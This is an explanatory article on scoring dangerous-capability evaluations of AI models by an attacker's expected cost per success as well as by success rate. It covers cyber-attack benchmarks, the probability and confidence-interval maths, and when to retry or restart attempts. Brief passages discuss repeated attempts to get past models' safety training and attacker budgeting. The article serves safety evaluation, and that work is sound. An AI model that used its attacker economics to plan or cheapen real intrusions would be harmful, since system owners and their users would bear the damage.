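# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities by what a success costs the attacker

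## What does a success rate leave out about a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer system, or help a person do it. Evaluators give the model a task, let it try many times and report the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. *When Success Rates Mislead*, published by the security company Irregular in December 2025, proposed also reporting the average amount an attacker would spend to get one success, including spending on failed attempts. The choice of figure matters because AI developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or should stay unreleased, and many have set in advance the level of ability that forces this decision. Should they define that level by success rate, cost per success, or both?

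### From a task to a threshold

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities differs from testing whether it behaves as its makers intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dangerous-capability testing as finding out what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. On this view, a skill is dangerous only when it weakens a constraint that kept a real person or group from causing harm. CSIS counts money among the resources an attacker may lack, along with expertise, equipment and access.

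In cybersecurity the task is often a "capture the flag" exercise. Evaluators hide a secret string, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. They repeat the task because a language model produces different output every time. If the model finds the flag in 22 of 100 attempts, its success rate is 22%. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and ran 16 attempts at each exercise. Evaluators can tell whether an attempt worked by checking for the flag, but a real attacker may have no such check.

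Evaluators cap the turns, tokens (word pieces), time, or money a model may use on each attempt, and the cap affects the success rate. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, includes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. So a success rate describes a model under a particular limit, and a rate of zero may only mean that the limit was too low.

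The result then informs a judgment about a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds as a common element in twelve developers' policies. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had become the first of its models to reach the company's Critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections, and that only a small group of testers would at first get access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI based its judgment on automated benchmarks and expert-supervised trials, not on a single percentage. Its definition of Critical describes what a model can do to well-defended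 systems and doesn't specify a success rate or a price.

### The cost of one success

The company Irregular opens with the example of a model that solves a task in 1% of attempts, at $1 per attempt. An attacker who keeps trying can expect to pay about $100 for a success, which Irregular points out many attackers can easily afford, even though a 99% failure rate makes the model look incompetent. Irregular's general measure, expected cost per success, is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The $100 is an average, and an unlucky attacker may pay several times as much.

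Irregular thinks evaluators came to use the success rate because of how people are tested, where repeated failure usually shows that someone lacks the skill. But a model may have the skill and succeed only occasionally, and an attacker can pay to run it again. If a model can complete an attack on its own, even rarely, the price of another attempt may be the main barrier left.

Irregular's *Publications* page dates the article December 18, 2025, but the measure was already in use. A week earlier, OpenAI had included Irregular's figures for GPT-5.2 in the model's system card, with average costs per success ranging from $3.70 to $12.90 across three kinds of challenge. Irregular averaged only over challenges that the model solved at least once, and it assumed GPT-5's prices.

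The article gives results from testing a leading model, which Irregular does not name, on two challenges. One depends on a misused encryption scheme. The other requires the model to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known software flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
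| Misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement through a network and use of a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The last column is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed for each success. At a 1.7% success rate, the model needs about 59 attempts at $3.81 each, or about $224. On the network challenge, where the rate is 4.16%, it needs about 24 attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965. The two measures rank the challenges in opposite orders. The network challenge looks more than twice as easy by success rate, but a success there costs over four times as much.

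The successful attempts were much cheaper than the average attempt, especially on the network challenge. Irregular explains in a footnote that a model stops when it reaches the flag, while a failing one can continue until it hits the step limit. That limit was 100 steps on the encryption challenge and 1,000 on the network challenge, which partly explains why the two challenges' costs differ so much.

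An attacker can't know beforehand which attempt at the network attack will work, so they have to pay for the failures too. Of the $965, about $7 goes to the attempt that succeeds and about $958 to the 23 or so that fail. Quoting only the $7.15 cost of the successful attempt would understate the attacker's bill by a factor of about 135. On the encryption challenge, the factor is about 78. A successful attempt there cost only a quarter less than the average one, so most of the understatement comes from the number of failures.

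These estimates are probably rough. Irregular does not give the number of attempts behind them, but one success in 24 attempts would give 4.16%, and one in 60 would give 1.7%. If the counts were that small, one more success would have cut the cost estimate roughly in half.

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" once a slim chance of success comes at a manageable price. That seems right for the challenge, but it is less clear for an attack on a live system, where defenders watch and respond. Irregular's article concedes that evaluations often fail to capture real-world costs. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study by Irregular and the cloud-security researchers at Wiz Research, notes that the measure covers only the use of the model. It leaves out the cost of developing an agent (the software that lets a model act on its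 own), fitting it to a target and paying any people involved. The figure could also be too high, because attackers with better tools than the evaluators might pay less, so Irregular wants a safety margin in any risk calculation that uses it.

### Equal rates, unequal danger

A 5% success rate means one success in twenty attempts on average. A success therefore costs about $2 if each attempt costs $0.10, and about $2,000 if each attempt costs $100. The higher cost would put off some attackers but not others.

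Real models with nearly the same success rate can differ in what each success costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. Claude Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 76.2%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, under a tighter spending cap, had 76.1%. Opus cost $3.18 per solved challenge and Flash $1.03, so someone on a fixed budget could buy about three times as many successes with Flash.

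A new model can be more dangerous than an old one without being more skilled. Irregular imagines a model that differs from its predecessor only in costing a hundredth as much to run. An attack that used to cost $100,000 would now cost $1,000, but a developer comparing the two models' success rates would find no change.

In actual releases, a change in cost is seldom easy to separate from a change in success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an estimate by Irregular that a successful solution with Astra cost roughly one-third as much as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same price per token. But Astra also succeeded more often, which by itself lowers the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on long, multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. The rate for evasion, the skill of staying hidden from security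 tools, barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular published no separate cost for evasion, so outsiders can't tell whether it became cheaper even though the success rate stayed about the same.

The cost also does not fall with every release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next model was slightly more capable, at a cost "similar to or slightly higher than" that of GPT-5.5.

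Cost per success can also mislead on its own. In the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42, but its success rate was only 9.4%. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts, which cost almost nothing, and succeeded in the other 11. An attacker choosing a model by cost per success would pick Sol and then find that it refused nearly everything. The low success rate makes this problem obvious. Irregular offers its measure as a complement to success rates for different reasons. It considers the success rate the natural way to tell the public how often a model gets things right, and cost the better guide to risk for certain kinds of attacker.

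### Which attackers cost holds back

Irregular has in mind groups with limited money and no state backing that attack many systems and do not much care which ones fall. It names several conditions that favour these wide-net attackers, and expects some combination of them to hold in any given case. One is that they can try many targets at once, so a few successes are enough. They can often retry even against a single system, because a failed attack over a network can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. Failure may also carry little penalty, since it is hard to prove who was behind an attack. And defenders have to pick out real threats from a mass of failed attempts and harmless traffic, which can cost them more than the attacker spends. Irregular argues that these groups can still afford an operation at $100 or even $1,000.

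The arithmetic depends heavily on retries. In a test, all 59 attempts target the same weak system. An attacker who spreads 59 attempts over 59 companies will find that some of them lack the weakness, and has to pay for the searching. Wiz Research and Irregular saw a mild form of this when they pointed models at a whole web domain that hosted their challenges instead of at one challenge at a time. The cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, though it stayed between $1 and $10.

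When attackers must get into one particular, guarded system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close the way in. Irregular accepts that a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more to these attackers than the price.

If the model never succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular treats the first success as a likely threshold, more important than a rise in the success rate from 0% to 1% suggests. The strength of the evidence from a failure depends on how much effort the evaluators made. A task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is strong evidence of a limit to the model's ability, but evaluators who give up after $2 have learned almost nothing. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to publish what they spent before giving up, including what they spent on tools and human help for the model. It also proposes basing the stopping point on how much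 money relevant attackers have, since a fixed number of steps is arbitrary.

Dollar figures go out of date. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. It suggests that evaluators either rerun their tests regularly or publish token counts alongside the dollar amounts, so that readers can work out the current cost.

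## How is the expected cost of a success calculated?

Irregular divides what a finished test cost by the number of successes in it. Turning that figure into a forecast of an attacker's bill takes a little probability theory. In the simplest case, an attacker runs a model at one task over and over, pays *c* on average for each attempt and stops at the first success. Every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened before. (Real attempts may not be independent in this way, for instance if a model keeps making the same mistake.)

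Call the expected number of attempts *N*. The attacker always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and since a failure changes nothing, the attacker then faces another *N* attempts on average. So

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *N*

which simplifies to *N* = 1/*p*. Each attempt costs *c* on average, so the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. This is where the $100 in Irregular's example of $1 attempts with a 1% success rate comes from.

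### The price of a failure

Failures and successes usually cost different amounts. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which works out the energy spent per solved engineering task, splits the formula to allow for this. In money, with *s* for the average cost of a successful attempt and *f* for that of a failed one, the split is

expected cost = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the expected number of failures before the first success. When *p* is small, the second term makes up almost all of the expected cost, as on Irregular's network challenge, where a failed attempt must have cost about $41.60 on average.

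The cost of a failure depends partly on when the attacker gives up. Irregular gives only the average cost of a successful network attack, $7.15. If no success had cost more than $15, an attacker who stopped every attempt at $15 would keep all the successes and pay at most about $353 for each, instead of $965. The evaluators' cost estimate therefore depends on the 1,000-step limit they chose.

Kassianik and colleagues let DeepSeek v4 Flash spend up to $2.10 on each of 117 Cybench attempts, then calculated what would have happened if they had stopped every attempt at $0.80. The lower cap would have cut the success rate from 86.4% to 76.1% and total spending from $48.88 to $30.43. The 89 successes under the lower cap would have cost about $0.34 each. The higher cap added 12 successes at about $1.54 each, which raised the average cost per success.

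These figures are a third of the costs per solved challenge that Kassianik and colleagues published. They ran each challenge three times and seem to have divided the spending on all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. DeepSeek v4 Pro's total of $64.58, for example, is more than twice what a single round could have cost under its $0.75 cap. If this is an error, it affects every model equally and doesn't change how they compare, but Claude Opus 4.8's cost per successful attempt would be about $1.06 instead of $3.18.

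Pooling different tasks causes a separate problem, because the pooled cost per success may not match the cost for any of the tasks. Suppose two tasks each cost $1 per attempt, and one has a 50% success rate while the other has 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the evaluators will have spent $200 and seen about 51 successes, or roughly $3.92 per success. But a success costs an average of $2 on the easy task and $100 on the hard one.

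### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) avoid the pooling problem by calculating *c*/*p* separately for each problem, and they call the result the cost-of-pass. They study what it costs to get useful work done, building on the economist Michael Farrell's 1957 theory of productive efficiency, which compares producers by their lowest possible cost of making a unit of output. Here the producer is a language model and the unit is one correct solution.

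If *p* is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. To keep the comparison finite, Erol and colleagues add a human expert, who they assume nearly always gets the answer right. The "frontier" cost-of-pass of a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and the expert. They price the expert at up to $20 for a problem from the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, and at $58 for a graduate-level science question.

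The frontier also applies well to attacks, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model or hire a specialist. An expensive new model therefore adds little on a task that someone could already get done for less.

The expert's price can dominate the results, though. Each model tried each problem eight times. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77% of its AIME attempts right at about 2 cents each, or less than 3 cents per success across all problems. Yet with o3-mini and the expert as the only options, the frontier averages $2.03 per problem. Nearly all of that must come from problems that the model never solved, since each is charged at the expert's $20 and a tenth of the problems would be enough to add $2 to the average.

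Eight failures are weak evidence for giving up on a model. A model that succeeds on 31% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. At 2 cents per attempt, its true cost per success would be about 6 cents, but after eight failures the calculation would record $20.

Erol and colleagues also found that random guessing can make a useless model look excellent by this measure. They told a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the cost-of-pass is four times the cost of a guess. On the science questions it came to $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model paired with the expert. These guesses are worth buying only if the buyer can tell which ones are right.

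Which model looks cheapest also depends on how "success" is defined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it got right all 20 times instead puts Astra second and Sol third. A business that needs dependable work should care about this second measure, but cost per successful attempt is more useful to an attacker who can retry.

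### Budgets for a chosen chance of success

An attacker who spends exactly the expected cost may still not succeed. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same expression for language models, assuming a perfect verifier (a check that always recognises a success). At a 1% success rate and $1 per attempt, the expected cost is $100, and an attacker who spends that much has a 63% chance of at least one success and a 37% chance of none.

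To find the budget for some chosen chance of success *q*, set 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *q* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Round *n* up to a whole number and multiply by *c*. For the 1% task at $1 per attempt, this gives:

| Chance of at least one success | Budget | Multiple of the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | 0.7 |
| 63% | $100 | 1.0 |
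| 90% | $230 | 2.3 |
| 95% | $299 | 3.0 |
| 99% | $459 | 4.6 |

Half of attackers succeed by $69. The average is higher because an unlucky minority pays several hundred dollars.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the budget is roughly *c*/*p* multiplied by ln(1/(1 − *q*)). For a 95% chance of at least one success, the multiplier is ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the budget is about three times the average cost of a success. This approximation works well for success rates up to about 10%. For Irregular's two challenges, the full formula gives budgets of about $667 for the encryption scheme and $2,850 for the network attack.

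An attacker can succeed with less than the expected cost. Someone with $10 to spend on the $100 task has a 9.6% chance, so if a thousand people each tried with $10, about 96 would succeed. The expected cost is a better forecast of spending for an attacker who wants many successes, because good and bad luck tend to average out. A hundred successes would cost $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only about $1,000.

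Two attacks with the same expected cost can carry different risks, a limitation that Erol and colleagues acknowledge in their measure. For example, $1 attempts that succeed 1% of the time and $50 attempts that succeed half the time both have an expected cost of $100 per success. But an attacker with $100 to spend has a 63% chance of at least one success with the $1 attempts and a 75% chance with the $50 attempts.

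### Two successes are not many

So far we have treated *p* as known, but evaluators have to estimate it, often from a handful of successes. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts at $1 each. The estimated cost per success is $50, but a range of true costs would fit that result.

The textbook method gives a success rate of 2%, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, which is a range from −0.7% to 4.7%. The lower end can't be converted into a cost, because a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this method on small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages follow a bell curve only when there is enough data. If a model fails every attempt, the method's error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. Even with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals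 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the 1927 Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. For 2 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.55% to 7.0%. Dividing the $1 cost of an attempt by each end gives a cost per success of $14 to $182. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, gives $14 to $411.

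The choice between Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals is partly a matter of taste. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Clopper-Pearson almost always reaches its stated 95% coverage, whereas Wilson's coverage fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. Wilson's formula treats successes and failures alike, so its coverage would also fall to 89% at a true rate of 5%, which is much closer to the success rates in dangerous-capability tests. The low end of the cost range probably matters most for a safety decision, and both methods put it at $14.

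Precision depends mainly on the number of successes. With 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is still $50, but the Wilson range narrows to between $33 and $77. Those attempts cost the evaluators $1,000, ten times as much as before. If Irregular's $965 comes from one success in 24 attempts, which would match the published rate, the Wilson range is roughly $200 to $5,400. These ranges leave out uncertainty in the average cost of an attempt, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

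Resampling the data is a common alternative, but it can miss rare successes. Erol and colleagues calculated their intervals by simulating their sampling procedure 10,000 times. If a model solved a problem once in eight runs, a simulated set of eight can easily contain no success, and if it never solved the problem, no simulated set can contain one. These errors therefore push the estimated cost upwards. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the original estimate of $18.58 is below the entire interval of $23.11 to $28.09.

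### Tasks never solved

Surgeons face this problem when they have seen no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that this doesn't mean the risk is zero. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

The rule comes from the probability of *n* failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ when the success rate is *p*. Setting that probability to 5% gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because ln 20 is almost 3.

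After *n* failed attempts at a cost of *c* each, the evaluators have spent *n* × *c*. If the probability of success, *p*, could be as high as 3/*n*, the expected cost per success could be as low as *c* divided by 3/*n*, which is a third of the money spent. The expected cost has no upper limit, since *p* may be zero.

Irregular mentions in a footnote that one could estimate a confidence interval for unsolved tasks. By the rule of three, the expected cost of a success could be as low as a third of the amount spent without one. That is $3,333 for Irregular's task left unsolved after $10,000, and 67 cents for the one abandoned after $2. The approximation is rough for the $2 task because it can't have involved many attempts. The exact figure is 72 cents if the evaluators made 20 attempts at 10 cents each, and $1.29 if they made two at $1. Either way, they have ruled out only costs too low to matter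 to an attacker.

If evaluators see no successes, the lower limit on the expected cost of a success rises with the amount they spend, even though the model stays the same. To show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at least $10,000, they have to spend about $30,000 without seeing a success.

A best guess at the cost per success is higher than the lower limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian approach, which combines the observed failures with what people believed beforehand. Assuming beforehand that every success rate is equally likely gives almost the same upper bound on the success rate, 3/(*n* + 1). It also gives a 50% chance that the true cost per success is above about 1.4 times the money spent, or $14,400 for the $10,000 task. But this assumption means believing beforehand that the success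 rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it, which is hard to believe of a task chosen for its difficulty.

Winkler and colleagues give a medical example of how much prior information can change an estimate. None of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Taking into account an older agent's known risk of 0.15% lowers the bound to 0.11%. Evaluators could likewise use a model's results on similar tasks, but they would have to justify the comparison.

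This calculation applies to attempts made under the same limits. The results of $10,000 worth of short attempts are weak evidence of how one long attempt would go. In *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

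In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens. Every model's overall success rate was still rising at the cap. They describe scores cut off this way as lower bounds on what a model can do. To exclude flukes, they count a task as "unlocked" only if a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts. That's reasonable for tracking progress, but a model with a 20% success rate would fail this test about three times in four, even though an attacker using it would need only five attempts on average to succeed.

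More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench. In the simulated network attack that McFadyen and colleagues studied, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before the cap of 100 million tokens, and they think it had reached the limit of its ability. A plateau like this is much better evidence that a model can't do a task than zero successes at a single budget.

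Refusals can also produce zero successes. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts in one set of Cybench tests, at a total cost of $1.64. Kassianik and colleagues, who ran the tests, left its cost per success blank and attributed the result to the model's safeguards. The rule of three would put its success rate below 2.6%, but that bound applies only to an attacker who can't get past the refusals.

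## When do further attempts stop paying?

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the expected cost of a success only if that chance stays the same from one attempt to the next. It may well stay the same for a single task in a test, but it varies across different targets because some are much weaker than others.

Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 computer systems that look alike from the outside, and pays $1 for each attempt. Half of the systems are weak, and an attempt on one succeeds 10% of the time. The other half are strong, and an attempt on one succeeds 0.1% of the time.

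One attempt at each system costs $1,000 and yields about 50.5 successes, or roughly $20 per success. Nearly all of the successes are against weak systems. Breaking every system would take an average of 10 attempts for each weak one and 1,000 for each strong one, for a total of $505,000, or $505 per success.

The $20 figure applies to a wide-net attacker, who tries each system once and keeps whichever ones break. The $505 figure applies to an attacker who needs to break all 1,000. It is also the average cost for a single-target attacker who must break one particular system, doesn't know which kind it is and never gives up. Costs for single-target attackers vary widely. Half would succeed within $33, while those facing a strong system would pay $1,000 on average.

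### Learning from failed attempts

Each failure makes it more likely that the system is a strong one, so the next attempt is worth less than the last.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the system is weak | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Cost per success at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | $20 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% | $37 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% | $84 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% | $652 |
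| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.10% | $997 |

The success rate falls because the weak systems drop out, not because any system has become harder to break. Someone who applied the 5.05% average to every attempt would expect 7.5% of the systems to survive 50 attempts each, but 48% would.

If targets were free and unlimited, this attacker should never try the same one twice. But finding a target usually costs money. If finding each one cost $20, making a single attempt per target would cost $416 per success. It would be cheapest to make up to 19 attempts on each target before moving on, at about $76 per success. In general, the attacker should leave a target once another success there would cost more than the overall average cost per success.

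AI agents' results on software tasks are far more lopsided than in this example. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix problems in software projects. The intraclass correlation is about 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if attempts at the same task always end the same way. The paper found a correlation of between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and agent software it studied, whereas it would be only about 0.05 in the example of weak and strong systems.

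Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's tests of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. When an AI model tried the same task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. A simple statistical model predicts about 60%, assuming that all attempts are independent and that the chance of success depends only on the AI and on how long the task takes a person.

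Switching to a different agent program may not make a failing attack succeed either. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two agent programs running the same model on 7,102 shared tasks. One solved 47% on average and the other 33%, but tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other (rank correlation 0.67).

An attacker who can see which attempts worked should quickly learn which targets to drop. Srinivasan and colleagues used the success rate on half of a task's attempts to score the other half. When they compared one success with one failure from anywhere in the collection, the success had the higher score 97% of the time.

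Evaluators need to repeat each task to see how much the tasks differ in difficulty. One attempt at each of the 1,000 systems would give a 5.05% success rate whether or not the systems were equally hard. With two attempts at each, both would succeed about 0.5% of the time, twice as often as if every system had the average rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) similarly uses agreement between repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes in an agent's chances as it works through a task.

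### A small median and an infinite mean

Now suppose that the targets' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a target at random and keeps trying at $1 per attempt. Averaging the chance of *k* straight failures, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, over all success rates *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

Half of attackers fail on their first attempt, one in ten fail on all of their first nine, and one in a hundred fail on all of their first 99. The median cost of a success is $1, but the mean is infinite.

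The mean number of attempts is the chance that the attacker will need a first attempt, plus the chance of needing a second, and so on. This sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Targets with success rates between 1% and 10% contribute about $2.30 to the mean cost. Those between 0.1% and 1% are a tenth as common but ten times as expensive, so they contribute another $2.30. Each further tenfold drop in the success rate adds the same amount.

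The infinite mean matters less to an attacker who is willing to give up on some targets. Someone who abandons each target after 100 attempts would break 99% of them, at about $5.24 per success. Raising the limit to a million attempts increases the cost per success only to about $14. The average cost over many targets therefore depends on when the attacker gives up, and a figure published without that limit is hard to interpret.

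### Power laws over attempts

An even spread is one member of the family of beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape, and the even spread has both equal to 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the chance that *k* attempts all fail under any of these distributions:

B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, a standard integral. For large *k*, this chance is roughly proportional to *k*^(−α). A smaller α means more targets have success rates close to zero, and the mean cost is infinite if α is 1 or less.

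Researchers had already seen power laws of this kind in practice. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at mathematics and coding problems. Hughes and colleagues made repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. Both teams found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When attackers have broken nearly every target, that quantity is about equal to the share still unbroken.

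Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this power law puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests individually, and each followed an exponential. The power law appears only in the average, because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the rest.

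Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − 1. If success rates are spread evenly, the density is constant, so *b* is 1. One model they examined, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, had no such cluster of requests with success rates near zero. Every harmful request eventually succeeded, and failures declined faster than any power law.

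The exponent *b* determines how many attempts the last targets take. Halving the unbroken share takes twice as many attempts if *b* is 1, four times as many if *b* is 0.5, and 32 times as many if *b* is 0.2.

The coding-agent results suggest a low exponent. For a beta distribution, the intraclass correlation equals 1/(α + β + 1), so the values that Srinivasan and colleagues found would make α + β between about 0.2 and 0.4, and α smaller still. This inference is rough because even their largest collection has only about eleven attempts per task, too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero.

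Schaeffer and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They counted the problems with success rates too low to measure, then chose a curve that put that many problems in that range. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error. It still relies on an assumed shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, which accounts for most of the cost of breaking every target. Evaluators could more reliably report the cost of breaking half of the targets, or 90% of them.

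### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker whose attempt hasn't worked yet can either extend it or start again. Let *T* be the amount an attempt would have to spend before succeeding, with *T* infinite if it never would. If the attacker abandons every attempt once it has cost *t*, then

cost per success at cutoff *t* = E[min(*T*, *t*)] / P(*T* ≤ *t*)

The top of the fraction is the expected spending on an attempt up to the cutoff *t*, and the bottom is the chance that the attempt succeeds by then. The fraction is still the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate, but both now depend on *t*.

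For example, suppose 5% of attempts succeed after $1 of spending, another 20% succeed after a total of $10, and the rest never do. Stopping at $1 gives a cost of $20 per success. Stopping at $10 costs $9.55 per attempt on average and succeeds 25% of the time, or about $38 per success, so the shorter cutoff is cheaper. But if 70% of attempts succeeded at the $10 mark instead of 20%, the longer cutoff would cost about $13 per success.

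Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied this choice for computer programs with random running times in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). If the distribution of running times is known, restarting at the same well-chosen cutoff every time minimizes the expected time. For an unknown distribution, they proposed runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and proved that this keeps the expected time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

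No single cutoff suits every task. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that, for any fixed cutoff below the total budget, one uninterrupted attempt would be more likely to succeed under some patterns of completion times. If the budget covers at least two attempts, the cutoff is better under some other patterns. The proof assumes that restarting uses none of the budget.

Using one set of long runs to compare cutoffs also assumes that a short attempt looks just like the beginning of a long one. METR (2026) points out that this may be false if the agent knows its budget, since someone with a week may plan differently from someone with a day.

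Some attempts are too short to succeed, however often the attacker repeats them. In its July 2026 study, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The relationship is loose, and more efficient models may need fewer tokens.

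Restarting early worked badly for the coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded attempts to simulate abandoning the less promising half at 20,000 tokens and replacing each with a fresh one, under a total limit of 75,000 tokens. This lowered the share of tasks solved by about 5 to 8 percentage points compared with letting every attempt continue. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, limit and stopping rule.

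The first 20,000 tokens gave almost no clue to which attempts at a given task would succeed. None of the predictors did better than chance, including one trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. A replacement was therefore no more likely to succeed than the attempt it replaced, and less money was left to spend on it.

With larger budgets, splitting the budget across several shorter attempts can help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the full budget raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, and splitting didn't help until the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models tended to gain less,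 and three recent ones did worse on research-level mathematics with a split budget.

The best choice can also lie between one long session and many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave an agent 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle. Three independent sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 264-point gap means the stronger side wins about 82% of the time.

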